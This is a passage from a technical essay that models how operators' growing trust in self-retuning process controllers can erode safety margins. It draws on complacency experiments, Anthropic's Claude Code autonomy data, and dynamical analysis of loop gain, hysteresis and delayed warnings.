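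Savings then rose to about 30 per cent in nine months, as the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Direct control and good results produced more data, the data improved the controller, and Google intended to widen the boundaries in response. This resembles the trust loop, with a company's policy replacing one operator's attitude. Gamble and Gao report energy use but not how close the cooling came to its temperature limits, so the case doesn't show a runaway. The kind of learning involved is also uncertain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify the system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that confirms it.

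Larger samples are available for software. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models. The table shows the main changes with user experience, taken from jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*.

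| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Use of automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions or more) |
| Interruption rate | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly across new model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of the increase. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), which reproduces the study's text, suggests that trust built up steadily. It adds that part of the shift may come from users who prefer more independence changing the default setting as they get to know the agent. People who found the agent disappointing may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the experienced group's figure even if nobody's trust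 had changed.

The figures are evidence about authority but not learning, because Claude Code does not retune itself when a user grants it more permission. They show that people can give a machine more authority while also interrupting it more often. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which lists the study's main findings, describes experienced users as letting the agent run and intervening only when needed. Someone who approves every action has less reason to interrupt, so experienced users' higher interruption rate may reflect a different way of supervising rather than closer attention.

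### Watching less

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people notice failures in automation they supervise. Participants flew a simple flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

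After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability detected its failures substantially less often than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either routine. So detection suffered only when people had both steady automation and a heavy workload.

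The cooling plant's operator has both, with a dozen other machines to watch and a controller whose results barely change from day to day. Retuning makes matters worse, since each successful adjustment removes some of the variation that might have held the operator's attention. This is an inference, because reliability in the experiment varied by design, not through learning. The experiment also measured detection, not trust. The link to trust comes from other work, such as Lee and See's point that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often.

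A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports complacency in both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

The word "complacency" is open to dispute, because a missed failure doesn't prove carelessness. An operator with twelve machines has to check some of them less often, and the steadiest is the obvious choice. Suppose that, near its limit, the pressure in the cooling plant rings for 10 seconds after each of six jumps in demand per shift, and that the operator can spot the ringing only while it lasts. An operator who glances at the screen every 2 minutes has a 1 in 12 chance of catching each episode, and a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one during the shift. If growing trust stretches the interval to 10 minutes, the chance of catching at least one falls to 10 per cent. The longer interval may be a sensible use of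 time, but when the ringing goes unseen, nobody lowers the ceiling, and the next retuning starts from the same high gain.

Tan and colleagues call the general problem silent reliability degradation. The system doesn't indicate that it has changed, so operators have to infer the change from sparse and partly random errors while doing their other work. A loss of margin gives them even less evidence than these errors do.

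### Fewer interventions, less varied data

An operator who takes over the valve moves the plant in ways that the controller would not. A controller that learns from its records can use those movements to learn how the process responds. If the operator stops intervening, the records contain little except the controller's usual actions and their effects.

Suppose the cooling plant's controller calculates its gain from an estimate of how far the pressure changes when the valve moves. It fits a straight line to past valve positions and pressures. Standard statistics gives the typical error in the slope of that line:

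error in slope = noise / (√n × spread of valve positions)

Here *n* is the number of measurements. Suppose the true slope is 0.02 bar per percentage point of valve travel, the noise is 0.1 bar, and there are 1,000 independent measurements. The right gain is 2, which leaves a margin of 0.5.

| | With manual interventions | Automatic control only |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of valve positions | 5 points | 1 point |
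| Typical error in the slope | 3% | 16% |
| Gain if the slope estimate is too low by that much | 2.07 | 2.38 |
| Margin *m* | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The automatic-only data would need 25 times as many measurements to match the accuracy of the varied data. Even that assumes the valve moves independently of the noise, but under automatic control the valve responds to the noise. This can bias the estimate no matter how long the record is, and in the worst case it leads to the bursting described earlier.

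Engineers who maintain predictive controllers run tests on the plant because routine operation does not supply enough information by itself. Forbes and colleagues note that the experiments that produce the best data are also the most likely to push a plant beyond its operating limits. Commercial software therefore injects small steps into the process while the controller keeps running. In one test at a Saudi Aramco refinery, the software moved seven inputs at once over about four days.

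*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for which the same problem arises every day. It chose settings for the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building, and used about 9 and 13 per cent less energy respectively than the ordinary rule-based controllers. Each day it retrained on all the data collected so far. Every five minutes it evaluated 100,000 actions, discarded those it predicted would break a limit, and ranked the rest by predicted energy use and by how much its neural networks' predictions for them differed.

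The controller usually counted disagreement between its networks against an action, but occasionally, when exploring, it counted disagreement in the action's favour. Suppose the networks predict 100 kilowatts for one action, with a disagreement of 2, and 102 kilowatts for another, with a disagreement of 6. In normal running, the controller adds the disagreement and compares 102 with 108, so it takes the first action. When it explores, it subtracts the disagreement and compares 98 with 96, so it is likelier to choose the second. Without exploration, the controller would keep avoiding actions on which the networks disagreed and never collect the data needed to resolve the disagreement. Luo and colleagues accordingly say that it had to be conservative but also somewhat exploratory, to generate interesting data.

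The experiment's data also varied because the researchers alternated daily between the learning controller and the ordinary rules to compare them fairly. Every other day, the plant ran in a way the learning controller had not chosen. If satisfied managers had left the learning controller on permanently, the new data would have lacked that contrast. The old data would remain but would describe the equipment as it used to be, and the Mandan refinery's models went out of date in about a year.

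More automatic running also helps the controller learn, because it provides direct evidence about the controller's own settings. Google's controller improved while it was in charge. The harm comes when the process moves to conditions in which the controller has not operated for a long time, for example after a valve begins to stick or the operator restores an old pressure target. Some learning controllers also lose a second signal when people stop intervening, because they treat a missing override as approval. No experiment among these works varied trust and measured the effect on a controller's model, so the link between trust and learning rests on statistics and engineers' practice.

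### Getting out of practice

An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand may become worse at it, though the field evidence for this in process control is thin. The engineer in *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators quickly lose the feeling for how far to move the valves and other controls once predictive control is out of service. This is one practitioner's observation, without measurements, but Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation assumes the same loss of skill.

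Operators may get less and less practice if their self-confidence falls along with their skill. On the reliance curve from Gao and Lee's simulation, trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.6 give an average reliance of 0.82, so operators run the plant by hand 18 per cent of the time. If self-confidence falls to 0.4 while trust stays the same, reliance rises to 0.93 and manual control drops to 7 per cent. Operators then get less than half as much practice, which may lower their skill and self-confidence further. The effect weakens as reliance approaches its maximum of 1, but by then operators get almost no practice.

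Operators' self-confidence may not fall as their skill does, however, because an operator who stays in automatic gets no sign of growing rusty. Reliance then stays the same, and the loss of skill shows only when the operator takes over. They then need more skill than before, because a controller that has moved the plant closer to its limits leaves it in a state the operator would never have chosen, where a clumsy correction can do more damage.

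Loss of skill affects retuning less directly than the other changes do. An operator who feels unable to run the plant by hand is less likely to switch the controller off, for good reasons as well as doubtful ones. While it stays on, the controller keeps retuning from its present settings. Lost skill is also the slowest of these changes to reverse.

### When trust protects the margin

So far, more trust has mostly meant less margin. A good argument for the opposite is that distrustful operators interfere needlessly, making the controller perform and learn worse.

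Elnawawi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerlain and others, explain that operators may tighten a limit because of a faulty instrument or local conditions. These problems can take days or weeks to clear, and by then the operators may have forgotten to restore the limit. Each wrongly tightened limit removes one of the controller's ways of steering the process, so it may have to use an undesirable one instead, such as cutting the feed rate.

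A furnace controller might keep oil at 350 °C by adjusting the fuel and, if necessary, the oil flow. An operator who distrusts the fuel meter holds the fuel at its present level and forgets about it. On a cold night, the controller can then keep the oil hot only by slowing it down, which brings the furnace closer to the low flow at which it shuts itself off. Holding the fuel adds margin at the fuel limit but reduces it at the low-flow limit. An operator who trusted the controller would have let it keep adjusting the fuel.

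Interventions can also distort the tuning. In the cooling plant, the controller raises its gain when higher gains have coincided with smaller pressure errors. Suppose the gain was 1.4 on Monday and 1.5 on Tuesday, and under automatic control the pressure varied by 0.20 bar on both days. On Monday the operator took over unnecessarily for an hour, during which the pressure varied by 0.40 bar. This raises Monday's average to 0.208 bar, so Tuesday's higher gain appears to have worked better. The controller then raises the gain again, which reduces the stability margin.

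The same hour of manual control on Tuesday would have made the higher gain look worse and held it back. If operators intervene at random, these errors tend to cancel out, and ending the interventions only makes the record cleaner. But operators are more likely to step in when the controller seems twitchy, which happens at high gains. Their interventions then make high gains look bad, which roughly limits how far the tuning rule raises the gain. If an operator stops intervening altogether, the record becomes less noisy, but that limit also disappears.

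Trust can also improve the data the controller learns from. Step tests disturb production, but Forbes and colleagues say that some plants accept small, short-term deviations to get a controller that works well in the long run. An operator who distrusts the controller has little reason to allow such tests. A controller probably learns more from a few days of small, deliberate steps than from months of irregular manual control, so a plant with high trust and regular tests could end up with a better model than one whose operator keeps interfering.

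The argument is therefore right about needless interventions, but it doesn't cover the ceilings. Vargan and colleagues distinguish documented limits from the operators' own limits. An operator whose trust leads them to restore a forgotten limit to its documented value gives the controller back a freedom that engineers have already checked, but going past that value uses margin that nobody has checked. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's different functions. An operator can trust the controller to move the valve without trusting it with a higher ceiling, but seeing a steady pressure on the screen encourages both kinds of trust.

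## A joint model of trust and margin

Two equations, one for trust and one for margin, are enough to determine when the loop between trust and margin settles and when it runs away. The trust equation and the reliance curve come from Gao and Lee. The margin equation and its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the combined model to data. The model can therefore illustrate the mechanism, but it can't predict the margin of a real plant.

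### The two equations

With a prime for the rate of change per day, the model is:

- Trust: T′ = s (c(m) − T)
- Margin: m′ = κ (M(r) − m)

The first line is the simple trust equation in continuous form, except that perceived capability *c* now depends on the margin. It does so because the retuning that uses up margin also changes the record the operator sees.

The margin equation has the same form. *M*(*r*) is the margin that the controller would eventually reach if the operator's reliance stayed at *r*, and the adaptation rate κ sets how fast it gets there. The example uses:

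M(r) = 0.9 − 0.6r

The margin settles at a level that falls in a straight line as the operator relies more on the controller, from 0.9 under permanent manual control to 0.3 when the operator leaves the plant entirely to the controller. The line stands in for all the effects of greater reliance, such as higher ceilings and fewer interventions. *Trust-aware Safe Control for Autonomous Navigation* (2023) is a partial precedent, as it describes a controller that keeps a greater distance from pedestrians when its trust value for them is low. That value is the machine's estimate of the people around it, not an operator's trust in the machine, so the paper is a precedent only for the idea of a margin that depends on trust.

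Reliance follows the curve from Gao and Lee:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−5.13 (T − S + 0.09)))

Self-confidence *S* stays at 0.74 for now.

The last ingredient is *c*(*m*), and it is a guess. Call the rise in perceived capability per unit of margin spent the visible reward. The example compares two values:

- Strong reward: c = 0.2 + 1.5 (0.9 − m)
- Weak reward: c = 0.425 + 0.75 (0.9 − m)

Giving up 0.1 of margin makes the controller look better by 0.15 with the strong reward and by 0.075 with the weak reward. *c* cannot exceed 1 in either case.

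Trust and margin stay constant at 0.65 and 0.60. Trust of 0.65 gives a reliance of 0.5, which gives a target margin of 0.60, and both formulas for *c* then give 0.65. This point is an equilibrium, but the system does not necessarily settle there.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose a good week lifts the operator's trust from 0.65 to 0.70. Reliance rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and the margin eventually falls from 0.60 to 0.56. With the strong reward, perceived capability is then 0.707, which is 0.057 above the original trust level, compared with the initial rise of 0.05. With the weak reward, it is only 0.029 above. The table repeats this calculation, letting the margin settle fully each time before trust changes.

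| Trips completed | Trust, strong reward | Trust, weak reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.679 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.660 |

The loop gain *L* is the size of the returning change per unit of initial change. For small changes it is the product of two slopes:

L = (slope of c in m) × (slope of M in T)

At a reliance of 0.5, the reliance curve rises by 5.13 × 0.25 = 1.28 per unit of trust. *M* falls by 0.6 per unit of reliance, and therefore by 0.77 per unit of trust. The slope of *c* with respect to *m* is −1.5 with the strong reward and −0.75 with the weak one. Multiplying the two negative slopes gives a positive gain of 1.15 with the strong reward and 0.58 with the weak one.

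### Why the threshold is 1

In reality trust and margin change at the same time, at different speeds, and neither waits for the other. The threshold stays at 1 all the same. Let *x* be a small deviation of trust from the equilibrium and *y* a small deviation of margin, and let *a* and *b* be the slopes of *c* in *m* and of *M* in *T*, so that *L* = *ab*. Near the equilibrium:

- x′ = s (a·y − x)
- y′ = κ (b·x − y)

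Deviations that grow or shrink in proportion to exp(λt) satisfy these equations if:

(λ + s)(λ + κ) = sκL

A disturbance grows if λ is positive. The left side equals sκ at λ = 0 and increases from there. If *L* is above 1, it must therefore reach sκL at some positive λ, and the pair runs away. If *L* is between 0 and 1, both solutions are negative and the disturbance dies out. The rates *s* and κ cancel at the threshold.

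Control theorists have proved the result for a much wider class of systems. In *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems*, Angeli and Sontag cut a feedback loop at one point, feed in a constant value and record the value that eventually comes out. If every influence around the loop reinforces the change, then under some technical conditions almost every starting state leads to an equilibrium where this input-output curve has a slope below 1. In this model, that slope is *L*. In *Monotone Systems Under Positive Feedback*, Enciso and Sontag (2004) show that the full loop has the same stable equilibria as a single equation built from the input-output curve alone. The curve depends on *c* and *M* but not on *s* or κ.

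They were interested in cell biology, where researchers often know a response curve but not the equations behind it. Their method would also work in a plant without those equations. An experimenter could set the ceilings as operators with a trust of 0.6 would set them, let the retuning finish, ask people who watch the result to rate their trust, and then repeat the process for a trust of 0.7. If the two sets of ratings differed by more than 0.1, the loop gain would be above 1 in that range, whatever the exact form of the equations.

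### How fast it runs

Although *s* and κ don't move the threshold, they set the pace. If they are equal, the growth rate is:

λ = s (√L − 1)

With *s* = κ = 0.1 per day and the strong reward, the growth rate is 0.0074 per day, so a small deviation doubles in about 93 days. An operator could miss such a runaway for the first few months. If the controller retunes ten times faster, at κ = 1, the doubling time falls to 50 days. Even with instant retuning it would be 45 days, because the margin can then change only as fast as trust does. If the controller retunes ten times more slowly, at κ = 0.01, doubling takes about 500 days.

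The rates also affect where a plant ends up if it starts far from equilibrium. Suppose a new operator arrives with a trust of 0.75 in a controller with the strong reward and a margin of 0.70. The controller's record at that margin justifies a trust of only 0.50. If *s* and κ are equal, trust falls before the controller has reduced the margin much, and the pair ends with low trust and a generous margin. If κ is ten times *s*, the controller reduces the margin first, its record improves until it justifies the operator's trust, and the pair ends with high trust and a thin margin. Enciso and Sontag note the same limit to their reduction, which preserves the stable equilibria but not the set of starting points that lead to each.

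### Two settled states

With the strong reward, the runaway from the midpoint ends because the reliance curve flattens. An operator who already relies on the controller 80 per cent of the time has little reliance left to add. The model then has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Trust | Reliance | Margin | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Midpoint | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
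| Trusting | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The midpoint is a tipping point. Slightly more trust there moves the plant to the trusting state, and slightly less moves it to the cautious one, even with the same equipment and operator. With the weak reward, the midpoint is the only settled state, and every starting point leads to it.

*Detection of multistability, bifurcations, and hysteresis* (2004) shows that a reinforcing loop with an S-shaped input-output curve has two stable states for some range of feedback strengths. That supports the general pattern of two settled states, but the numbers in the table depend heavily on self-confidence, *S*. For the strong reward, the two settled states coexist only if *S* is between about 0.725 and 0.755. At *S* = 0.70 the only settled state has a trust of 0.99 and a margin of 0.38, and at *S* = 0.78 the only one has a trust of 0.31 and a margin of 0.82.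 A good or bad week at the manual controls could easily move an operator's self-confidence by more than the 0.03 width of that range.

Inside the range, the plant's state depends on its history. If an operator's self-confidence drops slowly from 0.78 to 0.72, trust jumps to the upper state when self-confidence passes 0.725. Raising self-confidence back to 0.74 doesn't undo the jump, which reverses only above 0.755. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. A bias in perceived capability has the same effect as a change in self-confidence. If the display overstates the controller's capability by 0.05, the only settled state is the one with high trust. Huang and Vishnoi find something similar in their delegation model, where overestimating the AI enlarges the set of starting points from which a learner eventually loses all skill.

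*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) derives almost the same mathematics from a model of how people use AI. People in the model can solve a task alone, accept an AI system's answer unchecked, or verify it. Accepting answers unchecked becomes more attractive when people see others do it, an effect Biswas calls social proof. In a simplified version of the model, two stable levels of unchecked use can exist only if social proof multiplied by the decisiveness of people's choices exceeds 4. The joint model of trust and margin reduces to the same equation, with 5.13 as the decisiveness and 0.6 times the visible reward in place of social proof. The condition becomes 5.13 × 0.6 × visible reward > 4, or a visible reward above 1.30.

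No choice of *S* can produce a tipping point when the product is below 1.30. Above 1.30, a tipping point is possible but not certain, because *S* must also fall within a narrow range. In Biswas's simulations of 400 people, the product reached 6 but no hysteresis appeared. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, random variation, and continual changes in the advantage of being careful, which kept the population from staying in the narrow range where two states coexist.

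### When spending margin shows as trouble

So far the controller has looked better as it used up margin. Near its limits, a plant may look worse because warnings appear. Perceived capability then falls as the margin shrinks, so the slope of *c* in *m* is positive and *L* is negative. More trust reduces the margin, and the resulting warnings lower trust.

If *L* is negative everywhere, the two-equation model always settles. Multiplying out the condition for λ gives:

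λ² + (s + κ) λ + sκ(1 − L) = 0

All the coefficients are positive when *L* is below 1, so no disturbance near the equilibrium can grow. The model also can't cycle endlessly, whatever the sign of *L*. On a chart of trust against margin, the equations shrink the area of any patch of starting points at the constant rate *s* + κ, but a closed cycle would enclose an area that never shrank. Huang and Vishnoi use a version of this test, the Bendixson–Dulac criterion, to rule out cycles in their model.

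A real plant may have a positive loop gain when the margin is large and a negative one when it is small. Suppose the strong reward applies down to a margin of 0.5, and below that each further 0.1 of lost margin makes the controller look worse by 0.3. The cautious state and the tipping point stay where they were, but the trusting state moves from a margin of 0.42 to just under 0.50, with a trust of 0.79. The loop gain there is about −2. If the operator sees the trouble promptly, trust and margin overshoot slightly after a disturbance and then settle. Delays and missed warnings can change this.

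The plant settles at the margin where trouble first becomes visible, so an engineer who makes problems visible earlier raises that margin for a trusting operator and a learning controller. But if ringing becomes visible only at a margin of 0.1, it has no effect on the trusting state, which stays at 0.42.

### When the operator loses self-confidence

An operator who relies on the controller for months may grow less sure of running the plant by hand. A third equation adds this effect, with a rate *q* for the change in self-confidence:

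S′ = q (0.89 − 0.3r − S)

An operator who always runs the plant by hand has a self-confidence of 0.89, and one who never does ends up at 0.59. At a reliance of 0.5, self-confidence is 0.74, so the midpoint is unchanged.

Reliance now reinforces itself in two ways. It lowers the margin, which makes the controller look better, and it lowers self-confidence, which makes manual control look worse. Both effects raise *T* − *S*, so they add up, and at the midpoint the condition for settling becomes:

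1.28 × (0.6 × visible reward + 0.3) < 1

As before, the rates drop out. The critical visible reward falls from 1.30 to 0.80.

| | Fixed self-confidence | Self-confidence falls with disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at the midpoint, weak reward | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Gain at the midpoint, strong reward | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| Critical visible reward | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Margin in the trusting state, strong reward | 0.42 | 0.35 |
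| Self-confidence range with two settled states, strong reward | 0.725 to 0.755 | 0.80 to 0.98 |

In the last row, the right-hand column gives the self-confidence of an operator who always works by hand. The range is six times as wide as before. Two settled states are possible only by coincidence when self-confidence is fixed, but once disuse lowers it, many different operators could end up in either state, depending on how they started.

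The weak reward still leads to a single settled state, but the plant is so close to the threshold that it recovers slowly. If all the rates are 0.1 per day, the slowest part of a small disturbance takes about 29 days to halve with fixed self-confidence and about 290 days with the added effect. Another disturbance is likely to arrive before the plant has recovered from the last one.

The figure of 0.3 is invented, and the evidence on disuse mostly concerns skill. Park and colleagues used four data sets to set the forgetting rates in their model. In one, endoscopists' detection of precancerous growths fell by 21 per cent after 12 weeks of working with an AI aid. In another, 38 per cent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots, although their hand-flying skills held up well. Each forgetting rate comes from a single observation, so any decline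 would have produced a perfect fit. The pilots' results suggest that after a year in automatic, operators of the cooling plant might still move the valve competently but be slower to recognise what the plant is doing. If their self-confidence reflected only their skill with the valve, it would hardly fall.

Loss of skill may also be harder to reverse than the equation for *S* implies. In that equation, an operator who returns to manual control regains self-confidence at the same rate *q* at which it fell. In Park and colleagues' model, people learn in proportion to the capability they still have, so someone who has lost nearly all of it recovers extremely slowly even if the AI is removed.

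### Settled but unsafe

A loop gain below 1 means that the plant returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance, but it doesn't show how much margin is left there. In the cooling plant, the trusting state's margin of 0.42 corresponds to a gain of 2.16. A sticking valve that makes the pressure swing at a gain of 2 would upset the plant immediately in this state. The plant would survive the same fault in the cautious state, where the gain is 1.44.

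It can also happen that no safe equilibrium exists. Suppose the controller uses margin twice as readily, so that *M*(*r*) = 0.9 − 1.2*r*, while each unit of margin brings half the visible reward:

c = 0.2 + 0.75 (0.9 − m)

For any given reliance, trust now settles at the same level as it did with the strong reward, and the loop gain at the midpoint is again 1.15. But the trusting state now has a margin of −0.06. The plant never reaches that state, because the relief valve opens or the pressure starts to swing when *m* reaches 0. That can happen only while reliance is above 0.75, so the operator's trust is above 0.86 when the plant fails.

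Reducing the loop gain would not necessarily help. If the visible reward is halved again, so that *c* = 0.425 + 0.375 (0.9 − *m*), and the operator's self-confidence is only 0.4, there is a single equilibrium with a loop gain of about 0.13. This equilibrium is very stable in the model, but its margin is −0.23. The operator relies on the controller 94 per cent of the time, and the controller's own target lies beyond the limit, so the loop moves steadily towards failure without any runaway. A designer would need to check where the loop settles as well as whether it settles.

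### Does trust return to a level?

The model assumes that trust moves towards the level the record supports. If trust instead accumulated good and bad news with no such level, every reinforcing loop would run away, however weak. Huang and Vishnoi's model behaves this way: nothing pulls delegation back to a particular value, and the middle equilibrium is a tipping point for all parameter values.

The data on people lie between the two cases. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman, Little and Manzie fitted one set of parameters to all their participants and got a pole of 1.00, which is what pure accumulation would give. When they fitted groups separately, the poles were slightly below 1, so disturbances halved within minutes. Over weeks of plant operation, even the slowest group's trust would return to its level quickly. Nobody knows whether the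 same holds for trust built up over months.

People may also lose trust faster than they gain it. If only the speeds differ, the threshold stays at 1, because it doesn't depend on *s*. Levelling-off, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* lists among the regular features of trust, matters more. In the Beta model, *s* shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the record. With a loop gain of 1.15, a deviation then doubles only when the record has become about 90 times as long. For an operator with a year's experience, that would take most of a century, so the runaway is very slow in practice unless something such as a new controller or a change of staff resets the record.

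### Individual operators and smooth curves

The reliance curve is an average, and an individual operator who switches between fully automatic and fully manual control can have two settled states even with the weak reward. In Gao and Lee's rule with a threshold of 0.27 and a self-confidence of 0.74, an operator in automatic returns to manual only when trust falls below 0.47. With the weak reward, staying in automatic leads to a margin of 0.3 and a trust of 0.875, so without random noise the operator never switches. An operator who starts in manual ends with a margin of 0.9 and a trust of 0.425, and also never switches.

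The smooth model predicts a margin of 0.60 for both, which could be correct as an average of many plants but wrong for every individual plant. Loop gain is therefore a better guide to a fleet of plants, or to an operator who adjusts ceilings in small steps, than to a single operator with an on-off switch.

Having several operators on one plant has the opposite effect. Suppose three people share the shifts equally, with self-confidence of 0.54, 0.74 and 0.94, and all form their trust from the same record. Their combined reliance rises less steeply with trust, because at most one of them is near the point of changing their mind at a time. With the strong reward, the loop gain at the midpoint falls from 1.15 to 0.98, and the tipping point disappears. Biswas's varied population benefits from the same effect. The benefit would be lost if the operators talked to each other and became equally self-confident.

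### One number for margin

In the cooling plant, *m* is the smaller of the gain margin and the pressure margin. At a gain of 2 and a target of 6 bar, the gain margin is 0.5 and the pressure margin is 1. If the operator raises the target to 6.4 bar, the pressure margin falls to 0.6 and *m* stays at 0.5. The factory gets more cooling and trust rises. The higher trust may then lead to a higher gain ceiling, which lowers *m*. A model that tracked only *m* would miss the pressure margin used to gain the operator's trust, and the later fall in *m* would seem to have no cause.

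Gao and Lee also warn about reducing automation capability to a single number. They point out that researchers have no standard measure of it and that a single number would be hard to estimate in a complex system.

### How large is the visible reward?

Everything so far depends on *c*(*m*), which nobody has measured. Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurising plant gives a rough estimate. In the earlier example, performance rose from 80 to 85 while the margin fell from 1 to 0.5, and trust rose by about 0.6 on the scale from 1 to 10, or 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The visible reward is therefore about 0.13. At a reliance of 0.5, the loop gain would then be 0.10, a tenth of the gain required for a runaway.

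To reach the critical value of 1.30 with the same coefficients, performance would have to improve by about 50 points for every 0.5 of margin given up. A controller could do this by improving from 35 to 85, but Rittenberg and colleagues' results suggest that people may never come to trust one that starts so badly. For a controller that already works well, the estimate makes it more likely that trust and margin will settle, with somewhat higher reliance and somewhat lower margin.

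Visible faults have a much larger effect on trust in the same equation. The smallest lasting pump fault, an average error of 15 per cent, lowers trust as much as a nine-point rise in performance raises it. If thin margins produced faults that operators could see, the loop gain would be negative and fairly large, and the faults would probably stop the loss of margin.

This estimate is weak. The five-point improvement and the accompanying fall in margin are both invented, and people in the pasteurising plant had no ceilings to raise. An operator may raise a ceiling after a quiet month because nothing has gone wrong, without much more trust than before. In the model, that would make *M* fall more steeply with trust than the assumed 0.6 per unit of reliance allows, and the loop gain would rise in proportion. If trust had ten times the assumed effect on the margin, even the small visible reward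 estimated from Lee and Moray's equation would be enough to cause a runaway, although the margin would reach 0 long before reliance reached its maximum.

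## Delays, missed warnings and the speed of retuning

In the two-equation model, if lost margin makes the controller look worse, trust and margin always settle, however strongly the operator reacts. This result assumes that the operator sees trouble as soon as it exists. In a real plant, a warning may take a month to reach the operator or never arrive.

### When warnings arrive late

Suppose the operator judges the controller by a smoothed record, such as a running average of recent pressure swings. Let *w* be the margin as this record reflects it, and *d* the rate at which *w* follows the real margin. The model then has three equations:

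- Trust: T′ = s (c(w) − T)
- Margin: m′ = κ (M(r) − m)
- Warning record: w′ = d (m − w)

Small deviations from the equilibrium still grow or shrink in proportion to exp(λt), where λ now satisfies:

(λ + s)(λ + κ)(λ + d) = sκd L

If the loop gain *L* is positive, the threshold for a runaway is still 1, for the same reason as before. If *L* is negative, so that more trust leads to warnings that lower trust, the equation becomes:

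λ³ + (s + κ + d) λ² + (sκ + sd + κd) λ + sκd (1 + |L|) = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test for such equations, says that every disturbance dies out if the coefficients of λ² and λ multiply to more than the constant term. Dividing by sκd gives the condition:

|L| < (s + κ + d)(1/s + 1/κ + 1/d) − 1

With three equal rates the limit is 8. Above it, the operator's corrections arrive so late that each one overshoots further than the last.

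In an example with invented numbers, all three rates are 0.1 per day, and each 0.1 of lost margin makes the controller look worse by 0.3. At equilibrium, trust is 0.65, the margin is 0.60 and *L* is −2.3. After a disturbance, trust and margin swing with a period of about 55 days, and the swings halve every 20 days. If each 0.1 of lost margin instead makes the controller look worse by 1.2, *L* is −9.2. The swings then have a period of 35 days and double about every 140 days, until the ends of the trust scale and the flattening of the reliance curve stop their growth.

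The sharper warning causes worse behaviour because the operator's opinion moves across its full range while the margin changes by only 0.08. An on/off alarm is sharper still. If trust heads for 0 when the alarm is on and for 1 when it is off, the margin swings by roughly 0.1 either side of the alarm's set point, assuming the swings are sine waves. With the alarm set at a margin of 0.3, the plant would therefore spend part of each cycle near 0.2.

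The limit is lowest when all three rates are equal. If the controller retunes ten times faster, at κ = 1, and the other two rates stay at 0.1, the limit rises from 8 to 24. Fast retuning makes this kind of oscillation less likely, but it has a drawback when warnings are random.

### Gradual delays and dead time

A running average reveals part of a change at once. A monthly report reveals nothing until it arrives, which engineers call dead time. With dead time of *D* days and equal rates *s* and κ, the limit on |L| is 1 + u², where *u* is the smallest positive solution of:

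2 arctan(u) + sDu = π

The table compares the two kinds of delay, with *s* and κ both at 0.1 per day.

| Average delay | Limit on the size of *L*, gradual delay | Limit on the size of *L*, dead time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 days | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 30 days | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| 90 days | 22.2 | 1.1 |

The gentle warning from the example, with *L* at −2.3, is safe with any gradual delay in the table. With dead time, its swings grow once the delay exceeds about 12 days, so a report that arrives two weeks late is enough to make them grow. If |L| is below 1, no delay can make the swings grow, because each trip round the loop makes them smaller.

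The high limit for a 90-day average is misleading in a different way. The average smooths the swings almost completely, so the operator hardly reacts to them and cannot amplify them, which keeps the loop stable. But if a valve begins to stick and the margin drops suddenly, the average shows only about a tenth of the drop after ten days, leaving the operator badly informed.

Operators who switch between fully automatic and fully manual control can keep cycling between the two even when warnings reach them instantly. Suppose, as before, that an operator takes over when trust falls below 0.23 and returns to automatic control when it rises above 0.77. With the gentle warning, automatic control lowers the margin until the operator takes over. Manual control then restores the margin, and it also restores trust if the operator can still see how the controller would do. With *s* and κ at 0.1 per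 day, the margin swings between about 0.35 and 0.81 every six weeks. An average over many such operators would look steady because they would be at different points in their cycles.

### Warnings that never come

So far the delayed warning has always arrived. Many real warnings depend on chance, like the ringing that follows a jump in demand.

Suppose warnings come at random, at an average of 0.1 per week, while the margin falls through its last 0.2. The chance of a week without a warning is exp(−0.1), or 90.5 per cent. If the weeks are independent, the chance of crossing the whole stretch without one is:

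exp(−expected number of warnings) = exp(−0.1 × 0.2 / speed)

The speed of retuning is measured here as the loss of margin per week. At 0.01 a week, the controller takes 20 weeks to reach the limit, the expected number of warnings is 2, and the chance of seeing none is 13.5 per cent. At 0.04 a week, it takes 5 weeks, the expected number is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is 60.7 per cent. The distance to the limit is the same in both cases, and the loop gain may be too, but only the faster controller usually reaches the limit without warning.

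The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | No useful warning at 0.01 a week | No useful warning at 0.04 a week |
|---|---|---|
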